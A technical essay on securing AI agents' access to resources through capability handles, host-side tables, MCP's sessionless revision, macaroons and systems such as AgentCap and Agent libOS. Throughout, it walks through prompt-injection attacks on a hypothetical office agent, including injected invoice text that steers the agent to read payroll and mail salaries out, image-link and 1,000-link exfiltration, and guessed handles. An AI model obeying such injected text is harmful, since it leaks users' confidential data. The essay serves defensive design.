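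The auditor's list gets shorter if each reference gives access to less. Some systems do the opposite for convenience. In Tahoe-LAFS, a storage system that Tennison describes, the address of a directory also gives access to everything beneath it. For payslips, the host could create a read-only reference to this month's salary file. If that reference leaked, an attacker could read the current salaries, but could not read those from earlier years or change anything.

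### How far short lifetimes and single use help

When a reference leaks, somebody has to revoke it. If five programs share one number, revoking it cuts off all five. Tennison suggests giving each recipient a separate number for the same resource, so that the owner can cancel one without affecting the rest. An agent's host can also create new numbers for each run and delete them when the run ends. If a number later turns up in the wrong place, the host can look up which run it came from.

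An expiry time limits the damage from a leak even when nobody notices it. Tennison gives the example of a password-reset link that stops working after 15 minutes. That is enough for many purposes, but a determined attacker who is already watching the mail can use the link in time. Similarly, if the payroll folder's number expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who finds it in a transcript, summary or backup the next morning can't use it. But the image trick sends the number to the attacker within seconds, and a script on the attacker's server can immediately present it to the file server if the file server accepts outside connections.

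Expiry also reduces the number of live references, which makes short references harder to guess. With six-character references, going from 10,000 live references to 100 raises the average number of guesses needed to find one from 218,000 to about 22 million. At a thousand guesses a second, that takes an attacker six hours instead of four minutes. With 128-bit references, the reduction makes no practical difference.

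A single-use reference stops working after the first successful call, so a copy that leaks after the agent has used it is useless. If a copy leaks earlier, an attacker can use it before the agent does. The model has to see the string before it can write it into a tool call, and injected text already in the context can get the model to send the string elsewhere first. If the attacker uses the reference first, the agent's own call fails, and the host should report this as a possible theft instead of silently issuing a replacement.

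Single use causes problems in ordinary operation. An agent that reads a folder twelve times needs twelve numbers and has to copy each correctly. If the connection breaks during a call, the host may be unable to determine whether the server has already used up the number. Mail filters and chat programs that open links to check or preview them can use up a number before the recipient opens the link. Servers also have to keep a record of retired numbers, or at least never assign one to a new resource, because otherwise a number in an old transcript could open that new resource.

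Unguessable strings are a sound choice when two ordinary programs exchange them over an encrypted connection and keep them out of logs. They also suit low-stakes sharing, such as giving a supplier access to its own invoice for an afternoon. A Swiss number in the model's context is a poor choice for the payroll folder, even with a short lifetime, because the file server would accept the attacker's copy as well as the agent's until the number expires.

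## Checking who presents the string

A server can check who presents a reference before accepting it. If the file server opens the payroll folder only for requests that carry the clerk's credential, an attacker who finds the folder's reference in an old transcript can't use it. The string then only names the folder, and the credential grants the right to open it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications call tools on separate servers, is the largest current test of this approach. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The July 28, 2026 revision removed the protocol's sessions, so servers that need to remember something between calls now give the model a handle, and the model passes it back.

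### Why MCP dropped sessions

Under the previous revision, a client and a server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier. The client's software sent that identifier in a header of every later request, so the model never saw it. A shopping server could keep one cart per session, so its `add_item` tool needed no argument to identify the cart.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions, mainly because server authors could not know how long a session would last. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so a shopping cart disappeared before the model could add a second item. Most desktop programs opened one session at launch and kept it, so every conversation in the window shared a cart and lost it at the next restart. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, describes a related hazard in which two conversations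 share state through one server and instructions from one influence the other.

A session also holds only one of each resource. Alexander imagines an agent that sends several subagents to research products. The subagents should fill the same cart, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they disrupt one another's browsing, and if they have separate sessions, they fill separate carts.

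Operators had practical reasons too. According to the release-candidate post on the Model Context Protocol blog, a session tied a client to the machine that issued the session, so a service running on several machines needed special routing and a shared store of sessions. Few servers benefited much from sessions. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, which Alexander cites, 90 percent did not use the session identifier in their own code, and 2.5 percent stored application data under it.

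His replacement for the session's cart looks like this, in shortened form:

```
create_basket()                                 -> basket_id: "bsk_a1b2c3"
add_item(basket_id="bsk_a1b2c3", sku="shoes")   -> 1 item in basket
checkout(basket_id="bsk_a1b2c3")
```

The server generates the handle when it creates the basket, and the model copies it into each later call. The agent in charge can give one `basket_id` to all its subagents and let each call `create_browser()` for itself. Because the handle is part of the conversation, it is still there when the user reopens the chat on another device.

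MCP passes handles as strings in results and arguments, and nothing in the protocol marks them as references. According to *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores*, the documentation of the third-party kit mcpkit, the proposal has no conformance tests. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a server supporting the new revision checks who is presenting a handle.

### What the guidance recommends

Alexander's advice to server authors is explicitly non-normative, which means that a server can ignore it and still comply with MCP. Three of his recommendations concern security:

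- **Opaque handles.** A handle such as `cart_user42_2026-03-11` invites clients to parse it and models to guess others like it. `bsk_a1b2c3` does not.
- **Where the server authenticates callers,** it should validate the pair `(handle, auth_context)` on every call. The authentication context is whatever the request proves about the caller, usually through an access token that the server can verify.
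- **Where it does not,** the handle is necessarily a bearer token. The server should generate it with at least 128 bits of cryptographically secure entropy and limit its lifetime.

He compares the authenticated case to Google Docs. A document's identifier appears in web addresses and browser histories, but an access control list determines who can open the document.

The handle in his own example, `bsk_a1b2c3`, is so short that even with random characters it would be easy to guess on a busy server without authentication. If the server checks callers, an outsider who guesses the handle still can't use it.

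The protocol's security documentation is firmer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* states that servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. It also recommends random handles and storing state under the key `<user_id>:<handle>`, with the user ID taken from the verified token. For the office's file server, that might look like this:

```
def open_folder(request, handle):
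    user = verify(request.access_token)      # the host attached this
    folder = folders.get((user.id, handle))
    if folder is None:
        return error("no such folder")
    return folder.contents()
```

The host attaches the token in a request header, so the token never enters the model's context and injected text cannot make the model repeat it. The tool must read the user ID from that token. If it accepted the ID as an ordinary argument, injected text could make the model supply another user's ID.

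The function returns the same error for a handle that doesn't exist and for one that belongs to another user, so that an outsider can't learn which handles are live. Alexander recommends more helpful errors for expired handles, such as "basket bsk_a1b2c3 has expired", so that the model will create a new one. A server can follow both rules by sending the helpful message only to the handle's owner.

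Tools that list handles need the same restriction. Alexander suggests offering one so that a model can recover a lost handle. But the maintainers removed `tasks/list`, which listed long-running jobs, because they saw no safe way to limit its results without sessions. A server that verifies users can filter the list by user, but without that check the tool would give every caller everyone else's bearer tokens, however random they are.

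The check also can't distinguish between callers who share a user ID. If the company's host connects to the file server through one service account, every employee has the same ID and the check accepts them all. Even if the clerk has a personal account, all of the clerk's agents share it. If a payroll handle is still in the notes from payslip day, the next morning's invoice agent can use it, because it runs under the same account.

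### The "handle hijacking" criticism

Two months before the final release, Pik (2026) warned in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* that "handle hijacking" would replace session hijacking. Pik is a product manager at Backslash Security, which sells software that monitors AI agents on employees' machines, and the post promotes that software as the remedy. The argument is still worth checking against the guidance.

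Pik's starting point is correct. The model never received a session identifier, so it could not leak one, but a handle in the conversation can end up in a support ticket, a chat message or a shared transcript. Alexander concedes this and lists similar places.

Pik's claim that whoever has the string can gain access holds for servers that have no authentication or skip the recommended check. A stranger's copy does not work on a server that looks up the handle together with the verified user. Pik advises making handles expire and checking that the person using a handle is the person who created it, which matches the official guidance.

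Pik's comparison of handles with sessions overstates the advantages of sessions. In a table, Pik describes sessions as bound to a network address, an encrypted connection or a user. MCP's earlier guidance did recommend binding them to the user, but Alexander points out that the session manager in the official Python kit routed requests by session identifier alone. Any other authenticated user who obtained the identifier could take over the session. Pik also lists the server's ability to invalidate a session as an advantage, but a server can delete a handle just as easily.

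In another of Pik's attacks, a malicious tool response gives the model a handle that the attacker controls, and the model uses it. In the office, the agent might then save its payment summary in the attacker's folder. Checking the owner helps here too, because the attacker created the folder and the file server therefore finds no entry for that handle under the clerk's ID. The check doesn't stop the attack if the attacker has shared the folder with the clerk, or if the server that receives the data is malicious.

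Pik also warns about `requestState`, a block of data that an MCP server sends when it needs an answer from the user partway through a call. The client returns it with the answer, so that any machine can continue the work. In the release-candidate post, a server asks whether to delete three files. Its `requestState` is in base64, a reversible encoding, and decodes to `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`. A client could change the list after the user had approved it. *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, from the identity software vendor Descope, therefore calls for integrity protection. The server can add a code, computed with a secret key, that covers the files, the user and an expiry time. Alternatively, it can store the list and send only a random lookup key.

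The criticism remains valid on one point, that developers now have to build the security boundaries. Akamai, another security vendor, says this while crediting the revision with eliminating session hijacking at the protocol level. The Agentic AI Foundation warns tool authors that an unlimited handle only moves the risk to another layer. According to Descope, they may overlook that risk because a basket ID looks like a business object rather than a credential, and so nobody thinks to examine the code that handles it.

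### A session identifier that attackers could predict

An identifier hidden from the model was not safe either. In October 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6515, a flaw in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to the C++ web framework Oat++. According to JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), the server's session ID was an instance pointer, the address of an object in the program's memory.

Addresses are neither random nor unique over time. When a program frees an object, its memory allocator often assigns the same address to a later one. An attacker who can reach the server could open and close sessions, record their addresses, and wait for the server to reuse one for a real user's session. The attacker could then send requests under that session to make the server return malicious responses to the user's client. If those responses reach the model's context, the attacker can inject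 text without writing a document that the agent reads.

JFrog rated the flaw 6.8 out of 10, a medium severity. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability record classifies it as use of insufficiently random values and listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

Either of the official recommendations would have prevented the hijacking. An attacker could not feasibly have guessed a random identifier, and a check on the caller would have made even a correct guess useless.

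### Binding a token to conditions or a key

The access token that proves the clerk's identity is usually a bearer reference too. It is safer than a handle because it stays out of the context, but anyone who copies it from the host or a log can impersonate the clerk. Two established techniques limit what a thief can do with a stolen token.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the macaroon in 2014, in *Macaroons*. It is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, known as caveats, but from which nobody can remove them. The server starts with a secret key *K* and uses HMAC, a keyed one-way function, to compute a chain:

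```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 8812")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = invoices")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 17:00")
```

The token contains the three pieces of text and only the last result, `s2`. A holder can add "operation = read" by using `s2` as the key for another step. Removing the time limit would require `s1`, which the holder cannot compute from `s2`. The server has *K*, so it recomputes the chain, compares the final result with the one in the token, and checks that every caveat is true of the request.

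Before passing a token to a subagent, a host could narrow its access from the invoice folder to one file without contacting the file server. The narrowed token still works for anyone who copies it. To tie it to a caller, the host can add a caveat that requires separate evidence, such as a fresh statement from the company's login service that the clerk is signed in.

The other technique is proof of possession, which RFC 9449 (2023) specifies for OAuth. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorization server issues an access token that identifies the matching public key. For each request, the client signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token. The receiving server checks the signature against that public key. Someone who steals only the token cannot sign a new statement.

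For an MCP server, the proof does not cover the body of the request, and the protocol's examples send every tool call to the same address with the same method. A proof for reading an invoice would therefore also fit a request to read the payroll. Encryption normally keeps outsiders from capturing a proof, and the server can refuse identifiers it has already seen. But the proof shows only that the host sent a request, not that the clerk wanted the action inside it.

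### AgentCap's short-lived tokens

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system, AgentCap, that issues a separate token for each action instead of one for the whole session. It sits between the model and its MCP servers. When the model proposes a tool call, it also declares a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine then decides whether to sign a token, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

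The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. An agent can delegate it to another agent in the same session, but only for the same action and resource, and without raising the call limit or extending the expiry time. Each delegation must also reduce the number of further delegations allowed, so chains cannot grow indefinitely.

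In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and the recipient must not come solely from untrusted content. That last rule checks where a value came from rather than who is making the call.

The researchers tested AgentCap on two benchmarks of injected text, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054). The table shows the results with and without AgentCap.

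| Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

The reductions are large, but each figure comes from a single run. The researchers also wrote the policies themselves, knowing the benchmarks' tools and user tasks, although they fixed the policies before testing and included no rules against particular attacks. An office that writes its own policy may forget to protect an argument or label a source as untrusted. Each of these omissions let some attacks succeed against GPT-4o. The other successful attacks aimed only to change the model's written answer, which a gateway for tool calls does not control.

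Signatures probably contributed little to these results. In both benchmarks, the attacker works through the legitimate agent, which requests tokens under its own identity, so the policy's other conditions have to stop the attack. A smaller scenario supports this reading, since a baseline that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before reaching its limit, while the full system blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work. The evidence for binding comes from two other scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

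The trust score that AgentCap keeps for each agent is a bigger concern than speed, since signing and checking add less than 0.2 milliseconds per step. The score starts at 0.8, and every denied call multiplies it by 0.7. The banking policy requires at least 0.8 for sending money, so one denial lowers the score to 0.56 and stops new payments. At the default recovery rate, the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. An attacker who cannot steal money could still use injected text to provoke a denial and hold up the company's payments.

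### A misled agent passes the check

Checking the caller has a serious drawback in capability design, because it once again separates a resource's name from the right to use that resource. The model chooses the handle, and the host attaches the clerk's token to it. Hardy's compiler was in the same position when it combined a user's file name with its own license. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out in their introduction that injected text need not bypass an authorization check if it can redirect an agent that is already authorized.

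On payslip day, the injected paragraph contains an instruction to fetch the salary list. The model calls `open_folder` with the payroll handle, and the host adds the clerk's token. The file server verifies the token, finds the handle under the clerk's ID and returns the salaries. The model's next call mails them to the attacker, even though every check worked as designed.

If handles are predictable, the injected paragraph can name the payroll folder as `folder-2` even if the host never gave that handle to the invoice agent, and the server will open the folder because the clerk is allowed to open it. Several of the established services that Alexander cites as precedents use predictable handles. GitHub, for example, numbers its pull requests in sequence, so injected text can direct an agent to any of them that the user can open. If handles are long and random, the attacker can't name a folder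 unless its handle has leaked. A server that checks callers still benefits from unguessable handles, because the check does not protect users from their own agents.

Defenders of the check can reply that it was meant to stop a different attacker, one who has obtained a copy of the string. If the image trick sends an attacker the payroll folder's Swiss number, the attacker can open the folder at once. With a handle tied to the clerk, the attacker gets an error, wherever the copy came from. To reach the salaries, the attacker then has to work through the running agent, using the agent's tools and subject to any limits and logs the host applies. This is a substantial gain because the host can control the calls it sends but cannot track every copy of a string.

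Checking who presents the string makes sharing harder, and easy sharing is one of the attractions of capabilities. Alexander lists handing a basket to a colleague as a benefit of explicit handles. If the server stores the basket under `<user_id>:<handle>`, the colleague's request fails. To allow the sharing, the server needs a record of who else may use the basket, which is an access control list.

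The host could also limit a misled agent by obtaining a separate token for each run, so that the invoice agent's token does not cover the payroll folder even though the clerk's account does. AgentCap's session binding does something similar. But every server would have to distinguish individual runs, and MCP's guidance covers identifying only the user. The host needs no such change, because it already tracks which run produced each call.

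## Keeping references in a host table and showing the model only handles

Since the host can identify which agent requested each tool call, it can keep a private list of references for each agent. The host shows the model a short handle for each entry, such as the number 3, and swaps in the real reference when it carries out the call. Some operating systems keep such a list, called a capability list or c-list, for each ordinary program.

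### The table and the lookup

The host needs one routine to add a reference to an agent's table and another to use it:

```
def grant(agent, resource, operations):
    handle = next_number(agent)              # 1, 2, 3, ...
    table[(agent, handle)] = (resource, operations)
    return handle                            # the model sees only this

def call(agent, operation, handle):
    entry = table.get((agent, handle))
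    if entry is None:
        return error("you have no such handle")
    resource, operations = entry
    if operation not in operations:
        return error("this handle does not allow that operation")
    return perform(operation, resource)
```

Suppose the office runs one agent for the clerk's request and a separate one on payslip day. The host's table might contain these entries:

| Agent | Handle | Real reference | Permitted operations |
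|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 1 | Invoice folder | list, read |
| Invoice agent | 2 | Mail sender | send |
| Payslip agent | 1 | Invoice folder | list, read |
| Payslip agent | 2 | Mail sender | send |
| Payslip agent | 3 | Payroll folder | list, read |

Before the first model call, the host adds a line to the invoice agent's context that identifies handle 1 as the invoice folder and handle 2 as the mail sender. The descriptions help the model choose, but the host never reads them back. If the injected paragraph leads the model to try handle 3, the host looks for an entry under the invoice agent and the number 3, finds none, and returns an error, even though the clerk has the right to open the payroll folder.

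The value of `agent` has to come from the host's loop. If the model supplied it as an argument, injected text could get the invoice agent to use the payslip agent's table.

The real reference can take any form, including an open connection, an object in the host's memory, a Swiss number or a handle from an MCP server. If an MCP server returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, the host could replace it with its own handle 4, so that the server's string never reaches the model. A developer has to specify which fields of each tool's result contain handles.

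### Why a guessable 3 is harmless

Unix has used guessable handles for decades. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that the program passes to later calls that read or write. The first file a program opens usually gets 3, because 0, 1 and 2 stand for its standard input, output and error messages. The kernel looks up each number only in the calling program's table, so a program that guesses numbers can reach only files it already has open.

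In the earlier guessing attack, the name `folder-2` was dangerous only because all agents shared one list. When each agent has its own table, handles don't need to be secret. A handle can be a single digit, and a stranger who finds "3" in an old transcript can't use it to gain access.

Agents need stricter rules than Unix programs for reusing handles. Unix gives a newly opened file the lowest free number, so one program may use 3 for several files in turn. That works because the program's variables keep track of which file is open. A language model's context, however, still contains text that used the handle for its previous resource. If the host revokes handle 3 for the payroll folder and then assigns 3 to a folder that suppliers can read, the model may follow an earlier line in its context and save a salary summary where suppliers can read it.

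Cap'n Proto, a protocol through which programs call objects in other programs, also reuses its numbers. Its schema (Sandstorm, 2013) allows reuse only after both sides have released a number, since a message containing the old one might still be in transit. A model can't release a number this way, because the text stays in its context until the host removes it. The host should therefore never reuse a number during a run.

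The other difference is in what a child inherits. A Unix process normally starts a child with a copy of its own descriptor table, and programs have leaked open files to their children this way. If a host did the same for subagents, a subagent that the payslip agent started to look up a postal address would also receive a reference to the payroll folder. Each subagent should start with an empty table, and the host should add only the references the parent passes to that subagent.

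### Four conditions and how they break

This protection depends on four conditions. Every effect on a resource must pass through the host. The model must be unable to change the table. Tools must declare which arguments are handles, and the host must resolve handles only in those arguments.

The first condition fails if the agent has another route to the files. A shell tool that runs under the clerk's account can open `payroll/salaries.csv` directly, whatever the table contains. A less obvious route is a mail tool with an `attach` argument that accepts a file path. If the mail tool opens the attachment itself, the model doesn't need a handle for the payroll folder.

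Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, therefore argues that the check belongs in the code that touches the resource. A confirmation step in a wrapper around that code is not enough, because another tool could bypass it. Zhang's system lets agents write their own tools in TypeScript, but those tools can reach the rest of the system only through one function, which sends every request to the same checks as the built-in tools. An MCP server that the host starts as a local program is harder to contain. It runs as native code under the host's account, so the office has to trust it or isolate it separately.

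Hosts can break the second condition by storing the table where the model can write to it. If the table is in `handles.json` in the agent's working directory, injected text can direct the model to add an entry for the payroll folder. A host that rebuilds its table from the conversation after a crash has the same weakness, because the attacker's invoice is part of the conversation and can contain a sentence such as "handle 3 is the payroll folder".

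Restoring a saved copy of the table can also undo a revocation. If the host saves an agent's state, revokes its access to the payroll folder and later restores the old table unchanged, the agent regains access. When Agent libOS creates a new agent from a saved state, it compares the saved rights with the current ones and leaves out any that have expired or been revoked.

Reading the table is less harmful than writing to it. A model that can read the entries learns the names of other agents' folders, which may be confidential, but it can't open anything with those names. But if the entries contain Swiss numbers, the model can leak them, and the table no longer protects the resources those numbers unlock.

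A common way to break the third condition is to add a fallback for convenience:

```
entry = table.get((agent, argument))
if entry is None:
    return open(argument)        # perhaps it is a path
```

A developer might let a tool accept file paths as well as handles so that older prompts keep working. An attacker can then ignore the handles and use a path. The tool's definition should instead declare a field that accepts only a folder handle, and the host should reject any other value, such as a path, a made-up name or a handle for the mail sender.

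File names inside a folder need the same care. If a tool takes a folder handle and a name, the model could combine handle 1 with `../payroll/salaries.csv`, where the two dots mean "go up one level". The host can reject such names, or it can give each file its own handle when the model lists the folder, so that the model never has to write a file name.

The last condition fails when a host expands handles wherever it finds them. For example, a host might treat `{{3}}` as a template and replace it throughout the model's output. On payslip day, injected text can cause the model to include `{{3}}` in an email to the supplier, and the host inserts the real reference just before sending. If that reference is a Swiss number, the attacker receives a working key that the model never saw.

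Expanding templates in documents is even worse, since the attacker then doesn't need the model. If an invoice contains `{{3}}` and the host replaces it with the folder's contents when it loads the invoice, the salaries enter the context before the model has produced any output. The host should resolve a number only when it appears in a declared handle field of a tool call, and treat it as plain text anywhere else, such as in the body of an email or an invoice.

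If all four conditions hold, the model can't reach anything outside its own table, but injected text can still trick it into using the entries in that table.

### Passing a reference to another agent

Private tables make it harder for agents to work together. If the payslip agent asks a checking agent to look at "folder 3", that number may be missing from the checking agent's table or refer to something else there. The host can solve this by translating references as they pass between agents, as long as each message keeps its references separate from its text.

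Call the payslip agent A and the checking agent B. A's handle 3 is the payroll folder. B has already received six references, and its own handle 3 is a folder of blank payslip forms. The transfer works as follows:

```
A sends:      body: "Please check the totals. It is number 3 in my list."
              refs: [3]

host finds:   (A, 3) -> payroll folder, list and read
host adds:    (B, 7) -> payroll folder, list and read

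B receives:   body: "Please check the totals. It is number 3 in my list."
              refs: [7]
```

1. The host reads the number in A's `refs` field and looks it up in A's table. If A had written 12 there without holding a handle 12, the host would refuse to send the message.
2. It creates a new entry in B's table for the same folder. It could remove the right to list files at this point, but it must not add any right that A lacks.
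3. It replaces the 3 in `refs` with 7 and delivers the body unchanged.

The 3 in the body gives B no new access. If B's model copies it into a tool call, the host opens the blank forms, which B could already read. If A had typed the number in the body and left `refs` empty, B would have received no access to the payroll. An attacker who gets a sentence about "folder 3" into B's context also gives B no new access.

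A Unix process can pass an open file to another process in a similar way. The sender attaches the descriptor to a message on a local socket, and the kernel adds the open file to the receiver's table, usually under a different number. Sandstorm gives the example of a program that opens a file on disk and passes the descriptor to a sandboxed process with no access to the file system.

CapTP, the Capability Transport Protocol, extends this translation to programs on different machines. It originated in E, and Cap'n Proto's calls are based on it. For each connection, each side keeps one table of the objects it exports to the other side, one of the objects it imports, and two that track calls in progress. One side's export table corresponds to the other's import table. A new connection starts with no valid numbers, so a number copied from an old connection refers to nothing until one side assigns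 it again.

Cap'n Proto splits each message that can contain references into `content` and `capTable`. A reference inside the content is only a position in `capTable`, where a descriptor identifies the object. The descriptor also specifies whose export table to use, because object 5 on the sender's side and object 5 on the receiver's side are unrelated. The schema advises libraries to hide these descriptors from application code and give it an object it can call. An agent's host can't hide the reference completely, because a language model has to write something to refer to the object. The closest equivalent is a number in a declared field.

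The informal notes *explain captp* show how the distinction looks in a message. A call to an exported object has the target `desc:export 42`, where the label marks 42 as a reference rather than an ordinary number.

SwingSet, which runs programs on the Agoric blockchain platform, is closer to an office host that manages several agents. Like E, it divides programs into vats. According to Agoric's *SwingSet Vat*, these run on a kernel like processes in an operating system. A vat sends messages by calling into the kernel and receives them through a function it registers at startup. Because every message passes through the kernel, the kernel can translate references between the sender's and receiver's c-lists.

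SwingSet can also clean up its c-lists. The kernel regularly triggers garbage collection inside a vat, which lets the vat drop imported references that nothing inside it uses any more (warner, 2024, *fix(swingset): use "dirt" to schedule vat reap/bringOutYourDead*). An agent's host can't run a similar check on a language model, since any handle still in the context might appear in the next tool call, so it has to remove handles when a task ends or when someone revokes them.

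If B runs on a different host, such as an accounting firm's, the office's host can keep the payroll reference and give the firm a forwarding object, or proxy. Simple Cap'n Proto implementations use proxies whenever three parties are involved. The proxies add a network hop and make it hard for the receiver to tell whether two of them lead to the same object. *3-vat/machine handoffs, certificates only, no handoff tables required* (Lemmer Webber, 2020) proposed a way for three machines to hand over a reference with certificates. For payroll data, the slower proxy has an advantage because the office can log each request and stop forwarding at any time.

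Developers who adopt one of these protocols directly can expect it to change. OCapN, a project to unify several incompatible versions of CapTP, describes itself as "pre-specification", and the Spritely Institute, which maintains one of those versions, warns users not to rely on the protocol's stability. The translation technique doesn't depend on either project. A host that runs all its agents in one program can implement it with the table above and a separate field for references.

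#### Names from outside and references that outlast a run

An early version of Cap'n Proto let a client ask for an object by name with a `Restore` message, which created a problem that translation avoids. Sandstorm describes an application that offered a default object only to its supervisor, which also forwarded `Restore` requests from outsiders. If the supervisor forwarded an outsider's request for the default object, the application would treat it as the supervisor's own and grant it. An unguessable name would not have helped, because then the supervisor could not have asked for the object either. As of version 0.5, the designers renamed the message and dropped the plan to use it for restoring saved references.

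If a host forwards a handle number from B to A without translating it, and then looks it up in A's table, B can use whatever A holds. The host must instead look up each handle in the table of the agent that supplied it.

Handles also stop working when the table disappears. In Cap'n Proto, a lost connection empties all four tables, and the only references that survive are those the program has saved in a longer-lasting form. The program may have to authenticate itself before restoring one. An agent that resumes its work the next day needs something similar. The host can save the real references in its own storage, check that the agent should still have them, and assign new handles in the new run. The agent's old notes may still mention handle 3, so the host should continue the old numbering or tell the model that the old handles no longer work.

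### Pet names in Endo Familiar

Numeric handles are inconvenient for people supervising an agent. Endo Familiar, a proof of concept for running agents with object capabilities in JavaScript, uses pet names instead. A pet name is a label that one party chooses for a reference, and it works only in that party's directory. The clerk and an agent can each use the name `payroll` for a different object.

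The name `folder-payroll`, which a model invented in the earlier example, is harmless in such a system. If the agent never received the folder, its directory has no entry under that name. Pet names can therefore be as readable and regular as the designer likes.

Readable names create a risk when an agent accepts a new reference, because somebody has to choose its name. Suppose an outside program sends the office agent a reference to an attacker's mailbox and suggests the name `finance-manager`. If the host automatically accepts the suggestion and overwrites an existing entry, the agent's next payment summary goes to the attacker, even though the model wrote the correct name. The host should not overwrite existing names, and the recipient or the user should choose the name for any reference that arrives from outside. Readable names can also reveal information. If an agent's transcript mentions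 a folder called `redundancies-november`, a reader can infer something about the redundancies without being able to open the folder.

Endo Familiar shows that people and agents can share references in this way. It is a proof of concept, so it offers little evidence about how well the design would withstand a determined attacker.

### Agent libOS

Agent libOS applies the same principle to long-running agents that create subagents and add tools to themselves. Its threat model assumes that the attacker controls the model's output and may know file paths and the identifiers of objects and tools. Security therefore can't depend on hiding any of these from the model.

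The system treats each agent as a process with its own set of capabilities. A capability records the type of resource, the permitted operations, its issuer and its holder, and it can also have an expiry date and a limit on uses. An agent can pass on only the same rights or narrower ones. The system refers to some resources by ordinary names, such as a file path within the working directory, instead of the numbers used in the design above. The effect is similar because the host converts the name to a standard form and checks it against the capabilities of the process that made the request.

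Before the host carries out an operation, six conditions have to hold:

- The process is still running.
- It holds a capability for the operation.
- The operation falls within any limit that the host has set for the task.
- A fixed policy or a person has approved it.
- The resource budget allows it.
- The request goes through one of the system's defined operations.

Approval can't make up for a missing capability. If the invoice agent has no capability for the payroll folder and asks to read it, the host refuses even if the clerk absent-mindedly clicks "allow", whereas in many agents the clerk's approval would be the only check.

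Agent libOS also separates the tools a model can see from the operations it may perform. Loading new instructions can show the model more tools without giving it new rights over existing resources, and hiding a tool's description from the model doesn't take away its right to use the tool. An auditor should therefore examine the capability table, because the list of tools in the prompt doesn't reliably show what the agent can access.

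Zhang reports that in tests of the complete system, all 33 tasks succeeded and passed their safety checks. There were 0 unauthorized effects out of 119 and 0 wrongly denied operations out of 119. The second figure matters because a host that refused everything would also have no unauthorized effects.

Another 42 runs used real language models. Twelve followed standard workflows, and all twelve were safe and completed the task. In fifteen of the other thirty, the model saw a limited selection of tools, and in the other fifteen it saw the full list. Thirteen runs in each group were fully correct, so there was no difference in this small comparison.

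Zhang describes these results as specific to the tested model and provider, and the samples are too small to support broader claims. If the twelve workflow runs were independent, twelve successes would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The stronger argument for Agent libOS is its structure, which an auditor can check by reading the code.

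The office has to trust the host program, its database, the operating system and anyone who approves requests. The paper does not claim to prevent prompt injection or to provide a sandbox as strong as an operating system kernel. It also documents an exception to its procedure, a read-only inspection of a Git repository (a store of versioned files) that runs before the ordinary permission check.

### Accepting any reference already seen in the context

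A host table requires a developer to decide which references each agent receives. A looser approach lets the model use any reference that has already appeared in its context and rejects those it makes up. Anthropic uses this rule for a tool with which its Claude models retrieve web pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, as documented in June 2026, the tool accepts only addresses that have appeared in one of three places:

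- The user's messages.
- The results of tools that run on the developer's side.
- The results of earlier web searches and page fetches.

It rejects addresses that Claude generates, as well as those that come from Anthropic's own code-execution tools.

The rule prevents direct data theft through web addresses, as in the image trick. An address with a salary at the end has normally never appeared in the conversation, so the tool refuses to fetch it. The rule also blocks web addresses that a model invents by mistake.

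The fetch tool's validation doesn't show that anyone authorized the agent to use an address. When the office agent reads the supplier's invoice, the file's contents arrive as the result of a tool on the developer's side. The fetch tool therefore accepts every address in the invoice, including any that the attacker inserted. The warning at the top of Anthropic's page lists only addresses from the user and from earlier searches and fetches. The wider list is further down, in a section on validation, so an auditor who reads only the warning would miss this route.

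Willison (2025) made a similar criticism when Anthropic released the tool. He had hoped that the surrounding software would restrict the tool to addresses from the user's own prompts, but noted that the actual rule "isn't quite that smart". His version would block the invoice's links, but it would also prevent an agent from opening web search results, which is one of the tool's main uses.

An attacker can extract data without making the model construct an address. Suppose the payslip agent also had the fetch tool, and the injected invoice contained a link to a page on the attacker's server. That page could list 1,000 links, numbered 000 to 999, all of which become acceptable once the agent has fetched the page. If the model then follows an instruction to open the link that matches the first three digits of the director's salary, the attacker can read those digits from the server's log. Choosing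 one of *N* links reveals up to log2 *N* bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 links.

Tools that repeat their input may open another gap. For example, a note-taking tool on the developer's side might return each note after saving it. The model could then write an address containing a salary into a note, and the address would appear in a tool result. Anthropic's documented categories don't exclude such an address. A host could close this gap by ignoring any string that the model wrote first.

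Anthropic acknowledges that some risk of data theft remains and advises against enabling the tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. It suggests disabling the tool or capping the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default. In the example with 1,000 links, a cap of two fetches would still leak three digits. Restricting the tool to a list of known sites is more effective, as long as the attacker can't publish pages or read logs on any of them.

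For folders and mailboxes, the seen-before rule would be much weaker than a table. The attacker would only have to write `folder-2` in the invoice, and the host would accept it because the name had appeared in the context. A host can avoid this by accepting only references that it recorded when it granted them.

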